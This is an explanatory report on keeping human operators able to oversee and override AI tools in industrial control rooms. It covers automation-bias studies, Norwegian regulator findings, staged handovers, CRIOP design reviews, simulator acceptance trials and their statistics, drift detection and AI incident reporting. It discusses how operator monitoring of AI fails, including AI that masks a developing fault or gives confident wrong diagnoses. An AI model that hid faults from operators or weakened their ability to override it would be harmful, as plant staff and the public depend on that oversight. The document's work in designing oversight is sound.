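Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated two forms of automation bias in 1999 with students in a flight simulation. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, about two-thirds of the students with the aid followed the recommendation anyway.

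Both errors can happen in control rooms. FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio took the lack of alarms to mean the grid was healthy, and an operator at the invented gas plant might cut the feed because the tool reports a stuck valve when the actual fault is a broken sensor. Mosier and others found similar errors among professional pilots, so experience alone does not prevent them.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

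Researchers disagree about whether these effects grow as automation takes on more of the work. According to the "lumberjack" model, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, more automation improves performance while it works and worsens performance when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this model in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The model rests on a 2014 meta-analysis in which Onnasch, Wickens and others combined 18 experiments.

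The meta-analysis ranked the automation in each experiment from least to most and compared that ranking with people's results. The correlations could range from −1, if results always got worse with more automation, to +1, if they always improved. Routine performance improved with more automation, with an average correlation of 0.51 across 16 experiments. In the nine experiments that tested how people did the task by hand after the automation failed completely, performance got worse with more automation (−0.34). Situation awareness also fell (−0.29), but this result was only just statistically significant.

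The harm after a breakdown was much greater, at −0.90, in experiments that compared tools that only analyse information with tools that also help choose the action. At the gas plant, the first kind of tool would say "the outlet valve is stuck" and the second would add "cut the feed". A likely reason for the greater harm is that people think about the process when they have to choose the action themselves. But judging by the results for each experiment, the −0.90 figure appears to come from only two of them. It is a reason to be cautious about recommendations, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a plant.

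Participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the model with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator. The crews carried out test procedures on a pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system. At some point a valve failed to close.

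| | The 2014 meta-analysis | Jamieson and Skraaning |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Mostly students | Licensed nuclear crews, eight in each condition |
| What failed | The automation | A valve in the plant |
| Routine performance with more automation | Better | Not measured |
| Performance after the failure | Worse | No clear difference |
| Situation awareness | Lower | Higher |
| Workload | Somewhat lower | No clear difference |

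Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model had little to offer designers of complex systems. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested it properly. Their most important objection is that the procedure system kept working, while the model predicts harm only when the help itself fails. More help from a working system could well make it easier to deal with a stuck valve.

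They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked crews how important various readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference, and the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the failure. Crews did rate themselves as more out of the loop with more automation, as the model predicts, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave those ratings little weight.

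In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their conclusion. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they used three aviation events to argue that narrow definitions of automation failure leave out failures that matter. This is a fair criticism of the older experiments. A tool that suddenly stops is easy to stage in a laboratory, but real automation may keep running on bad data, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

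At the gas plant, the nuclear experiment is more relevant when the valve sticks and the AI works, and it gives some reason to expect that more help does no harm in that situation. The meta-analysis is more relevant if the AI fails and the operator has to continue by hand. Neither provides much evidence about an AI that keeps running and gives a plausible but wrong diagnosis, because the meta-analysis counted acceptance of wrong advice only as a sign of poor situation awareness.

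A company should assume that the trade-off is real until it has tested its own tool. If it is wrong, it will have paid for some unnecessary drills, but if it wrongly assumes there is no trade-off, its operators will discover the problem during an upset. Slides published by the US National Academies suggest limiting automation to diagnosis, and note that this reduces both the benefit and the risk.

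### What the Norwegian regulator found

Norwegian drilling is a practical example of the same problem. Johnsen and Aminoff warn that highly automated drilling could make operators complacent and delay a critical intervention. Bergh, Teigen and Dørum analysed Havtil's audits of automated well operations in 2024. Their main finding, as cited by Johnsen and Park (2025) in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, was that companies paid too little attention to human factors in both development projects and operations. Because the audits found this problem in operations too, there is little reason to expect experienced crews to correct what was missed during development.

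In 2025 Elisabeth Lootz of Havtil said in *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* that many companies rely on a person always being there to monitor the AI system and step in if it fails. But people have a limited ability to monitor automation without losing situation awareness, and they become less able to intervene effectively over time. Many digitalisation projects also fail to address overtrust.

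Havtil, the regulator, based this warning on what its staff saw in companies' plans and on research into other kinds of automation. It had no accident record to draw on, since companies had reported no AI incidents to it and nobody had developed criteria for reporting them. The evidence is still enough to reject "the operator will intervene" as a complete safety argument. A company that relies on operators to intervene has to give them the means to do it, and most of those means take time or reduce production.

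### Work that keeps operators involved

The most direct way for operators to stay engaged with the process is to run it by hand from time to time. In a 1996 follow-up to the complacency experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues handed the automated task back to some participants for ten minutes. Those participants noticed more automation failures afterwards. The experiment was short and used a simple simulation, so plants can't use it to decide how often operators should take manual control.

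The cost of manual operation depends on how much the AI saves. At Yokkaichi, the AI used 40 per cent less steam than manual control, so running the column by hand for one shift in 30 would give up about 3 per cent of that saving. Manual control can also cause upsets, so a company should schedule it for calm periods and exclude any process that people can no longer control safely by hand.

Operators can also stay involved while the AI runs. They could set its targets, or write down each hour what they expect the level to be in 30 minutes and then compare that with the actual level. A wrong prediction shows that either the operator has misunderstood something or the AI has made an error. Making operators press a button every ten minutes is less useful because it only checks that they are awake.

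Operators can make an initial diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that when AI replaces a person's analysis, the person may become a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. At the gas plant, the screen could prompt the operator to pick a likely cause from a short list before showing the AI's diagnosis. If the two differ, the operator has a reason to re-examine the problem.

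In an online experiment published in 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea and others on people choosing healthier meals. People relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think before accepting it than when it simply showed explanations. They also disliked the designs that worked best. Operators under pressure may pick the first cause on the list to get past the question, and even an honest answer takes time. The company should use this approach where the process allows perhaps half an hour, and let operators skip it when only minutes remain.

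### Practice without the AI, and with a wrong one

Operators need to practise for both the AI tool shutting down and the tool giving bad advice. A shutdown is obvious, but if the tool keeps running and identifies the wrong valve, the crew has to notice the error before it can respond.

Elin Bahner and colleagues reported in 2008 that, in an experiment with 24 people in a simulated process plant, those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked the tool's later diagnoses more thoroughly. But the training did not reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis. Checking more readings helps only if the operator looks at the right one and believes it.

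A drill should continue after someone spots the AI's error. The crew should then have to find the real cause and bring the pressure down, after which the instructor asks which reading first made them doubt the tool. Some drills should include correct advice, or crews will learn that the AI in the simulator is always wrong. Others should start with the AI failing slowly, for example because a sensor drifts over an hour.

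Johnsen and Park repeat Bainbridge's conclusion that operators of more automated systems need more training for rare interventions. If a company bought the AI to save labour, this training reduces the saving. A plant that gives each of its 25 operators two extra training days a year has to cover 50 days of work. It also needs instructors and a simulator that runs the same version of the AI as the plant.

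### Enough people for the worst case

The company should have enough operators on shift to handle the workload without the AI, even if the control room is quiet while the AI is working. This is especially important if one network fault could stop the AI on several units at once.

Suppose one operator supervises five columns like the one at Yokkaichi. Under manual control, the operator must adjust two valves on each column every 15 minutes. If each adjustment takes 2 minutes, including checking the readings, each column needs 4 minutes of work in every 15. Five columns need 20 minutes, which is more than one person can do. If operators should be busy for no more than 80 per cent of the time, one person can handle three columns.

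Extra staff cost money every day and may have little to do. Johnsen and Park want companies to assess boredom as well as high workload, because people who have been idle for hours can also respond badly to a surprise. Someone with other duties nearby can help only if the process leaves time to fetch and brief them. Otherwise, the company has to limit how many units the AI runs or let some of them shut down automatically when the AI fails.

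### Authority to override

The operators at Yokkaichi could stop the AI, yet they phoned to ask first. Operators are less likely to use a written right to override if they expect to defend every use of it. According to the National Academies slides, people will use automation they don't trust when a supervisor or the company requires it. A target such as "AI in control 98 per cent of the time" could put the same pressure on operators, even if the procedure lets them switch the AI off at any time.

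Control rooms could adapt the "just culture" defined in EU aviation law, in which front-line staff are not punished for actions that match their training and experience, though gross negligence and wilful violations remain punishable. Under a similar rule, the operator on shift would be allowed to return the process to ordinary control without asking, and would explain afterwards. Reviewers would then ask what the operator saw, even if the AI turned out to have been right.

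Some overrides will be mistakes. A mistaken override does little harm if the ordinary controller can hold the process safely, as it could at Yokkaichi, but much more if the only alternative to AI control is a shutdown. Operators should also have to record when they override a protective limit that is separate from the AI, because their freedom to stop the AI does not justify letting anyone bypass a safety barrier.

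### Handing control back in stages

An AI in the control loop can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. Suppose the gas outlet at the invented plant slowly clogs, and the AI keeps the pressure steady by opening the outlet valve one percentage point a minute. The pressure curve stays flat until the valve is fully open, then rises to its limit in 8 minutes.

If the AI gives up control only when the valve is fully open, and cutting the feed takes 3 minutes to work, the operator has 8 − 3 = 5 minutes to respond. If it has to give notice when the valve reaches 80 per cent, which happens 20 minutes earlier, the operator has 25 minutes. Johnsen and Park note that people in a crisis can need 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly, so the late handover would probably fail, while the early one could work.

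A staged handover could proceed as follows:

1. The AI gives notice when it nears the edge of the range in which the company has tested it, or when it has to work unusually hard.
2. The ordinary controller takes over from the valve's present position, so that the valve doesn't jump.
3. The operator reads the handover message and checks the main readings, while a colleague takes the other alarms.
4. The operator changes a setpoint or takes manual control if necessary, one valve at a time.
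5. The operator confirms the takeover, and the AI stays off until someone has found the cause.

The operator can't do much with a message that reads only "AI control disabled". Bainbridge reported that operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The handover message has to supply as much of that knowledge as possible in a few lines.

| What the message must contain | Example |
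|---|---|
| What has changed | "AI has stopped controlling the gas outlet valve" |
| Who or what is in control now | "Ordinary pressure controller in control" |
| Why | "Valve more than 80 per cent open" |
| The present state | "Pressure 47 bar, steady" |
| What the AI has been doing | "Opened the valve from 50 to 80 per cent in 30 minutes" |
| Time left | "Valve fully open in 20 minutes, pressure limit 8 minutes later" |
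| What is uncertain | "Blockage or faulty valve signal" |
| What to check first | "Compare outlet flow with valve position" |
| What happens if nobody acts | "Automatic shutdown at the pressure limit" |

The line about what the AI has been doing matters most in this case, because without it a steady pressure would look reassuring. The time left is an estimate, so the message should give the shorter end of the range. If the AI has failed too badly to write the message, separate software should fill in what it can from the control system.

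Early notice means more handovers, some unnecessary, and operators may come to resent them. Engineers also have to keep the ordinary controller tuned and tested, although the plant rarely uses it. If the process doesn't allow operators enough time to take over even with early notice, the system should go straight to a safe state and leave the operator to deal with what follows.

### What operators know about the information they use

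To write that message, designers need to know what information operators use when they take over. Logs show which screens operators opened but not what they heard, such as a radio call from a field operator or a remark at shift change that a valve has been slow since Tuesday. At the gas plant, an experienced operator who saw the outlet flow drop might first ask whether the maintenance crew had closed something, while a tool with only process data would report a stuck valve.

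Companies often consult operators too late in development. In *Et menneskesentrert perspektiv på kognitiv teknologi i petroleumsindustrien*, a study for the Norwegian petroleum regulator, Ernstsen, Aulie and colleagues (2021) interviewed people in the industry and found that companies treat operators as a scarce resource and save them for the late stages, when the requirements are more specific. By then, developers have chosen the model and its inputs. Operators can still improve the wording on a screen, but adding the maintenance crew's work permits as a data source may mean starting again.

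Ernstsen and colleagues report that developers struggle to include users' criteria when they choose a model, because nobody knows exactly how people will work once the tool is in place. This difficulty helps explain the delay. Even operators, who know the current work, can be wrong about how it will change. One way to address this is to have a crew handle a few upsets in a simulator with a rough mock-up of the tool, and to note every reading, question and phone call. The developers can then check which of those sources the tool lacks and which ones the new display would hide.

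In March 2026, Bergh told Norway's Safety Forum, where the petroleum industry's employers, unions and authorities meet, that Havtil had found few initiatives since 2022 to strengthen workers' involvement in AI (*Arbeidstakermedvirkning i utvikling og bruk av nye teknologier som KI*, 2026). When the forum asked its members what they were doing, one employers' association and two unions replied to Havtil, describing limited activity. Inspections also showed no clear improvement across the industry. Bergh proposed joint training and checklists of questions for workers to ask.

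Operators must stay involved after the tool goes into service, because engineers may retrain the model on new data. Vatn and Myklebust want AI specialists to keep working with users throughout the tool's life. For a control room, that means repeatedly taking experienced operators off the shift roster and paying others to cover for them.

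## Approving the control room and checking it in use

Operators may act too late when the AI is wrong, even with good training, enough colleagues and a clear display. A company can look for weaknesses by reviewing the design with the people who will use it and by measuring what crews do in a simulator. It should do the review early, when changes are cheap, and take the measurements before it relies on anyone to act within minutes. It has to keep checking once the control room is in use, because the model, the plant and the operators' habits all change.

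### Reviewing the design with CRIOP

CRIOP (crisis intervention and operability analysis) dates from 1990, and Johnsen and colleagues revised it in 2025. It combines checklists with a discussion of possible accidents. The workshop takes two to five days, and the whole analysis usually takes 10 to 30 working days.

The group needs a neutral leader who knows human factors, someone to take notes, an instrument engineer, a process engineer and the project's own human factors specialist. It also needs two, or preferably three, control room operators with different backgrounds, at least one of them senior. Other specialists join for particular topics.

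The seven checklists contain 236 questions on general matters, control and safety systems, job organisation, layout, working environment, procedures and training. "Yes" is always the desired answer. Participants fill in the lists beforehand, so the meeting can concentrate on the questions answered "no". They then vote on which problems matter most and give each recommendation a responsible person and a deadline.

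The checklists cover how the room should work. The group also goes through two to four scenarios event by event to find out how it would work in an upset. They chart the events on a large sheet of paper, with a row for each actor and time running from left to right. For the invented gas plant, the rows might be the operator, the field operator, the pressure controller and the AI tool. A note in the tool's row reads "reports stuck valve", and a later one in the operator's row reads "cuts the feed". Arrows connect causes to effects. For each arrow, the group asks whether the earlier event was enough to cause the later one or something else also had to happen.

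At every note where the operator does something, the group asks what the operator would perceive, understand and expect next. It asks whether the operator could misunderstand the message, which the operator would trust if the tool and the second pressure sensor disagreed, and what would happen if the message never came. It also asks how a different action at that point could cause harm. The group might find that the operator would wait for the tool to confirm the alarm because the second sensor is two screens away. It would then record this as a weak point, trace its causes and consequences, and check which barriers exist and which are missing.

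Johnsen and colleagues recommend scenarios in which several barriers fail and the operators are under stress, perhaps with one operator absent. They say the scenario should make participants uncomfortable with the solutions they have chosen. This is good advice for an AI project because its developers will have seen many demonstrations in which the tool was right.

### What the 2025 revision added for AI

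The revision added 20 questions and removed 12. Several of the changes matter for AI, although Johnsen, Aminoff and colleagues (2025) call them minor in *Bakgrunn og resultater fra MAS prosjektet*. The group must now ask whether people have enough time and information to prevent an incident, whether operators can see what the automation is doing and why, and whether they can easily take over. Other questions cover gradual failure that leaves the operator in control, and the use of operator feedback and incident data to improve the algorithm.

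An appendix by the human factors specialist Barry Kirwan contains 50 more questions, mostly adapted from aviation. One is whether at least one display of the system's status uses data the AI has not filtered. Another is whether simulations have included an unexpected shutdown of the AI. Kirwan calls the guidance preliminary and recommends reviewing it within a year or two. He also advises against using language models for safety-critical tasks.

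A group has to discuss these 50 questions rather than just tick them off. One is whether the AI can act if the operator does nothing in a dangerous situation with little time left. A "yes" could mean that the AI acts unless somebody objects, and the British nuclear regulator rejects assistive systems of that kind. The group has to discuss what the AI would do and what would happen if it were wrong.

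CRIOP also has a limitation that better questions can't fix. Everyone in the workshop knows something is about to go wrong, and nobody has to respond in real time. An operator may sincerely say "I would check the second sensor" but not do it when 24 alarms are sounding.

### Validation in a full simulator

In nuclear power, developers test the finished design with crews in a simulator that reproduces the control room and the plant's behaviour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this integrated system validation. In its review guide, NUREG-0711, the NRC asks for participants who are representative of the plant's staff and excludes members of the design team. It also separates measures used to decide whether the design passes from those used to help explain the result.

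| | CRIOP | Full-simulator validation |
|---|---|---|
| What participants do | Discuss a scenario event by event | Handle the scenario as it develops |
| When it is possible | From the first concept | When the design is nearly finished |
| What it finds best | Missing information, unclear roles, awkward layout | Late responses, unnoticed errors, overload |
| What it can miss | How long people really take | Problems in scenarios that nobody ran |

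CRIOP is probably enough for a tool that searches documents, or for a diagnostic tool in a slow process where the ordinary alarm leaves operators hours to respond. A company needs simulator trials if it counts on operators to act within minutes, or if the AI hides alarms or controls equipment whose failure could be dangerous. The simulator must reproduce the displays, competing work and process response that affect the task, but it doesn't need to reproduce the whole plant.

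For these riskier uses, the company should do both a CRIOP analysis and a simulator trial. CRIOP should come first because it can find problems, such as two screens that should be one, at lower cost. Johnsen and colleagues give the example of a change that costs at most $100 during analysis but could cost up to $100,000 once the plant is running.

### An acceptance trial for the gas plant

The trial should use working crews of the normal size, with the training the company plans to give everyone. An instructor can play the field operator and make the usual phone calls. Crews should know that the tool may be wrong, but not when it will be. Some runs should be uneventful, or crews will treat every small deviation as the start of the test.

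In the stuck-valve example, the pressure reaches its limit at minute 12 and cutting the feed takes 3 minutes to work, so the last useful moment is minute 9. The company might require action by minute 8, which leaves a minute for delays that the simulator doesn't reproduce. It could then run these scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI | The valve sticks, and the tool gives the right cause at minute 1 | Crew cuts the feed by minute 8 |
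| Alarm flood | The valve sticks and sets off 24 alarms, and a cooling pump stops as well | Crew cuts the feed by minute 8 and deals with the pump within its own time limit |
| Missing AI | The tool freezes without a message before the valve sticks | Crew cuts the feed by minute 8 |
| Confidently wrong AI | The valve sticks, but the tool reports "faulty pressure sensor, 91 per cent" | Crew cuts the feed by minute 8 |
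| Bad sensor | The level sensor drifts, so the display, the alarm and the tool all use a false level | Crew reduces the inflow by minute 80, before the separate trip has to act |

The wrong advice in the fourth scenario gives the operator a reason to do nothing. If the tool named the wrong cause but still recommended cutting the feed, a crew that followed the advice blindly could still pass.

To find out whether the tool helps, the company also needs runs without it. A crew that has just handled a stuck valve will be faster the second time, so the designers should prepare two scenarios of similar difficulty, A and B. Every crew runs both, but half use the tool only in A and the rest use it only in B. The order of the two runs should also vary between crews.

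### What to measure

**Time to notice** runs from the first usable sign of trouble until the crew shows it knows something is wrong, for example by mentioning it or opening the relevant display. Acknowledging the alarm is weak evidence, because operators also do that to silence the horn.

**Correct diagnosis** means that the crew names one of the causes the assessors listed before the trial. A crew may choose the right action for the wrong reason, which protects the plant this time but could fail in a slightly different upset.

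**Time to effective action** ends when the crew gives the command that will bring the process back and the equipment responds, so quickly moving the wrong valve doesn't count. The crew passes or fails on this measure, and the others help explain the result. A crew that noticed the problem at minute 2 and acted at minute 10 may have spent too long checking the AI. If it noticed only at minute 9, it needed a better warning.

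**Situation awareness** is harder to measure because assessors can't observe it directly. With a freeze probe, the instructor stops the simulation without warning and blanks the screens. Each operator then answers questions such as "Is the pressure rising?", "Is gas leaving the vessel?" and "What will reach its limit first?" Assessors compare the answers with the simulator's log. Freezing gives clear scores, but it interrupts the work and gives the crew a rest, so the company should measure response times in separate runs.

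With a live query, the simulation continues and the operator can look at the screens. The instructor asks whether the operator is ready for a question, then asks it and times the answer. A slow "ready" suggests a heavy workload, and a slow or wrong answer suggests poor awareness. But a question such as "Is the outlet flow normal?" may direct the operator to the evidence, so crews with and without the AI should get the same questions at the same points.

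Evaluators usually measure **workload** with a questionnaire after the run, such as the widely used NASA-TLX. One score for a whole run can hide a few minutes of unmanageable workload, so a quick rating during the run is also useful.

Eye-tracking can show which displays operators looked at, but not whether they understood them. Human Factors in Control's *Practical experiences and best practice in human factors across various sectors* (2025) summarises a Norwegian meeting where participants warned that people may behave differently when researchers study them. Participants also criticised human factors reports for being vague about what was a deviation and what to do about it. A trial report should state which criterion each crew failed and what the company must change.

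### What 20 successful crews prove

Suppose 20 crews run the scenario with the wrong AI and all of them act in time. If the true chance of failure is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 20 successes is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 20 times. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

**(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139**

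The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 14 per cent, or one crew in seven. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of runs, which gives 15 per cent.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45 per cent |
| 20 | 14 per cent |
| 59 | 5 per cent |
| 299 | 1 per cent |
| 2,995 | 0.1 per cent |

If one of the 20 crews fails, the upper limit rises to about 22 per cent. Many plants have only about five crews, and running each crew four times does not give 20 independent results. A crew that misunderstands the tool may fail all four times, and a crew that has seen the trick will probably recognise it the next time. Adding crews from similar plants would help if they use much the same displays and procedures.

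The company must fix the criteria in writing before the first run, including what happens after a failure. If the true failure rate is 10 per cent, a trial with 20 crews has a 12 per cent chance of showing no failures. At that rate, a company that runs the same trial up to three times, and reports only the one that passes, has a 32 per cent chance of being able to report no failures without improving anything. A new trial is justified after the company has corrected the cause of a failure, but the company should report the failed trial too.

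Response times give more information than a count of how many crews passed. Suppose the tool warns correctly at minute 1, which leaves 8 minutes until the last useful moment. The 20 crews typically take 3 minutes, and about two-thirds of them take between 2.2 and 4. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, a standard calculation called a tolerance limit gives 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of crews would finish within 6.2 minutes. For 99 per cent of crews, the limit is 8.1 minutes, slightly more than the 8 available.

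This result is stronger than the one from the pass count, but it depends on the shape of the curve. Crews that pursue a wrong diagnosis may form a separate, much slower group, and 20 runs may include none of them.

### Claims about rare events

No practical number of simulator runs can show that operators will fail less than once in a thousand upsets. The company has to break that claim into parts and find evidence for each. Software can replay thousands of cases through the AI without a crew. Crews can then concentrate on the cases where the outcome depends on what operators do.

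Suppose replay shows that the tool is wrong in 2 per cent of upsets. In 20 ordinary simulator runs it would be wrong only 0.4 times on average, so the trial would probably not show how crews handle its mistakes. If the company deliberately makes the tool wrong in all 20 runs and every crew copes, up to 14 per cent of crews might still fail when the tool is wrong. Wrong advice would then mislead the crew in at most about 0.02 × 0.14 = 0.0028, or 0.3 per cent, of upsets. With one upset every five years, that is at most about once in 1,800 years, before counting the protection from the separate safety system.

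The figure covers only the harm from wrong advice, but crews may also be late when the advice is right. The 2 per cent is an estimate, and the company cannot learn about a fault that nobody simulated from 3,000 simulated variants of a stuck valve. The company also cannot multiply the figure by the safety system's chance of failure if the AI tool and the safety system depend on the same sensor. The analysis has to identify such shared dependencies, and the bad-sensor scenario tests whether crews can cope with one of them.

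### What to watch in operation

Johnsen and colleagues recommend a new CRIOP review after a year of operation, when operators have developed their own ways of working. From the first day, the company should count alarms and AI messages together for each operator, compare the totals with the limits it set at approval, and look at the worst ten minutes of each upset. It should also record how often operators ignore or reject the tool's messages and how long they take to check them.

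Companies can neglect even routine monitoring and upkeep. The trade magazine Offshore reported that Havtil audited Equinor's onshore control room for the Valemon gas field and found that Equinor had not monitored the alarm system adequately and had failed to update the operators' interface. The revised CRIOP includes a question on whether the company has a system for recording and managing alarm rates over time.

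The AI tool's log contains only the events it detected, so the company needs a separate list of events from ordinary alarms, shutdowns, maintenance records and operators' notes. It can then calculate how many events the tool missed and how early it detected the rest. If the tool's typical lead over the ordinary alarm falls from 3 minutes to 1, and checking its warnings takes 1.5 minutes, the tool goes from saving operators 1.5 minutes to delaying them by half a minute.

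### When hardly anyone overrides the AI

A low override rate may mean that the advice is good or that nobody checks it. In the table, operators reject 4 of 200 recommendations in both cases.

| | Good advice, careful operators | Poorer advice, uncritical operators |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 4 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 4 | 2 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 | 2 |
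| Wrong recommendations followed | 0 | 18 |
| Override rate | 2 per cent | 2 per cent |

Comparing each of the tool's recommendations with the cause that people eventually found would distinguish the two. But this could take years if the tool is rarely wrong, and people may not investigate a small upset that ended well.

Seeded test cases are faster. The company gives operators a mix of recommendations that it knows to be right or wrong. With 20 of each, careful operators might reject 17 of the wrong ones and accept 19 of the right ones, while uncritical operators might reject only 2 of the wrong ones. The test must include right recommendations because an operator who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

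Airport security uses the same idea when it adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Screeners can hold a bag until someone reveals the test, but operators can't pause a chemical process in the same way, and false advice on a live display could cause a real upset. The company should therefore use a simulator or replay recorded data at a separate station. It should also spread the cases over several weeks, since people find errors more easily when errors are frequent. Even then, operators who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual and miss fewer errors than they would in normal work, so a poor score is a serious warning.

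### Detecting model drift

Model drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as the plant or its data change from what the model was trained on. Havtil warns that AI therefore needs more continuous monitoring than traditional systems. Johnsen and colleagues cite the engineer Missy Cummings's example of a Cruise robotaxi that hit an articulated bus. These buses are common in San Francisco, but Cruise had not retrained its neural networks for them.

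In a plant, early signs include more readings outside the tested range, more false warnings and growing disagreement with independent calculations. If the tool estimates a concentration that the laboratory measures every day, engineers can track the error directly. They express each day's error as *z*, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the usual average, and keep a running total:

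**new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + z − 0.5)**

The total stays near zero while the errors are normal. Suppose the tool starts to read one standard deviation too high. That is too small an error to stand out on a single day, but the total grows by about 0.5 a day and reaches 5 after about ten days. Engineers then investigate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a false alarm would come about once in two and a half years. A second total, with the sign of *z* reversed, detects readings that are too low.

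Warnings about faults are harder to score, partly because acting on a correct warning can prevent the events that would have confirmed it. If the tool predicts a blockage and the operator clears it, nothing further happens, and the warning may be logged as false. If engineers retrain the model on that log, it will learn to stop giving one of its most useful warnings. Operators need a quick way to record what they found.

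### Which changes need a new trial

A company should lock the version of the model it uses, block automatic updates from the supplier and keep the previous version ready to restore. The checks before any change, even one that doesn't alter the model, should depend on how the change could affect the operator's work.

| Change | Check before use |
|---|---|
| Clearer wording of the same messages | Several operators read and use them |
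| New warning threshold | Replay of past data, with a count of false, missed and late warnings |
| Retraining for the same task | Replay of the full test set, and crew runs where important answers have changed |
| New sensors or a modified plant | Replay with new data, and new crew runs with a bad sensor |
| The tool starts to recommend actions, hide alarms or control valves | Full trial |
| Fewer operators, or removal of an ordinary alarm | Full trial, even with the same model |
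| Use at another plant | Trial with that plant's crews and hazards |

Retraining a model can introduce new risks even when it improves average accuracy. Suppose the old model makes 50 errors in 1,000 test cases and the new one makes 30, but 20 of those 30 are in cases the old model got right. Operators may have learned to distrust the old model during start-ups. If the new errors occur during steady running, that experience will not help operators catch them.

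Havtil has already acted against a company for expanding its use of automation without enough evidence. Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* (2026) describes an order to Equinor about Novos, an automated drilling control system that the article does not call AI. Equinor had kept the system's qualification at "ready for first use" while the system spread to more rigs. Havtil called it a serious breach to use Novos on additional facilities without a qualification showing that it could meet the rules. It told Equinor to show compliance before adopting Novos on further facilities and set a deadline of 1 June 2026. The same reasoning would apply to a company that copies an AI tool from one control room to the next because the first has had no accidents.

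### Reporting AI incidents

As of 2025, Havtil had received no reports of AI incidents, and nobody had set criteria for reporting them. Havtil had not seen systematic reporting within the companies either. Companies must report serious accidents whatever the cause, so they would still have to tell the regulator about a gas leak that began with bad AI advice, but their report might not mention the AI.

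Havtil has since widened its audits of how companies qualify AI and manage its risks, according to PetroTimes' *Na Uy thanh tra việc ứng dụng AI trong ngành dầu khí*. It found that plans to use robots at Aker BP's Yggdrasil development broke the rules on qualifying technology and identifying risks. It also found that many companies lack a full overview of the AI they develop, buy or use, including AI inside suppliers' products. Those companies would struggle to report AI incidents whatever the reporting criteria, because they may not know that AI was involved. The audits should give companies a better overview of their AI, but they are not a system for reporting incidents.

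The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This excludes many of the most instructive cases. For example, if the gas plant's tool wrongly reports a sensor fault and the operator cuts the feed anyway, the only visible result is a short loss of production.

A company can set its own lower reporting threshold without waiting for a regulator. It could require a report whenever the AI hides or delays an important alarm, stops working without notice, moves equipment outside its limits, or gives wrong advice that could have led to an accident if followed. Each report should include the model version, the input data, what the operator saw and did, and the cause once it is found. Bergh wants AI systems to log events so that people can review them after operations as well as monitor them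 live. For a later review to work, the log must be able to reproduce the operator's screen at the time of the event, since an investigator who sees only the corrected data may not understand why the operator believed the tool.
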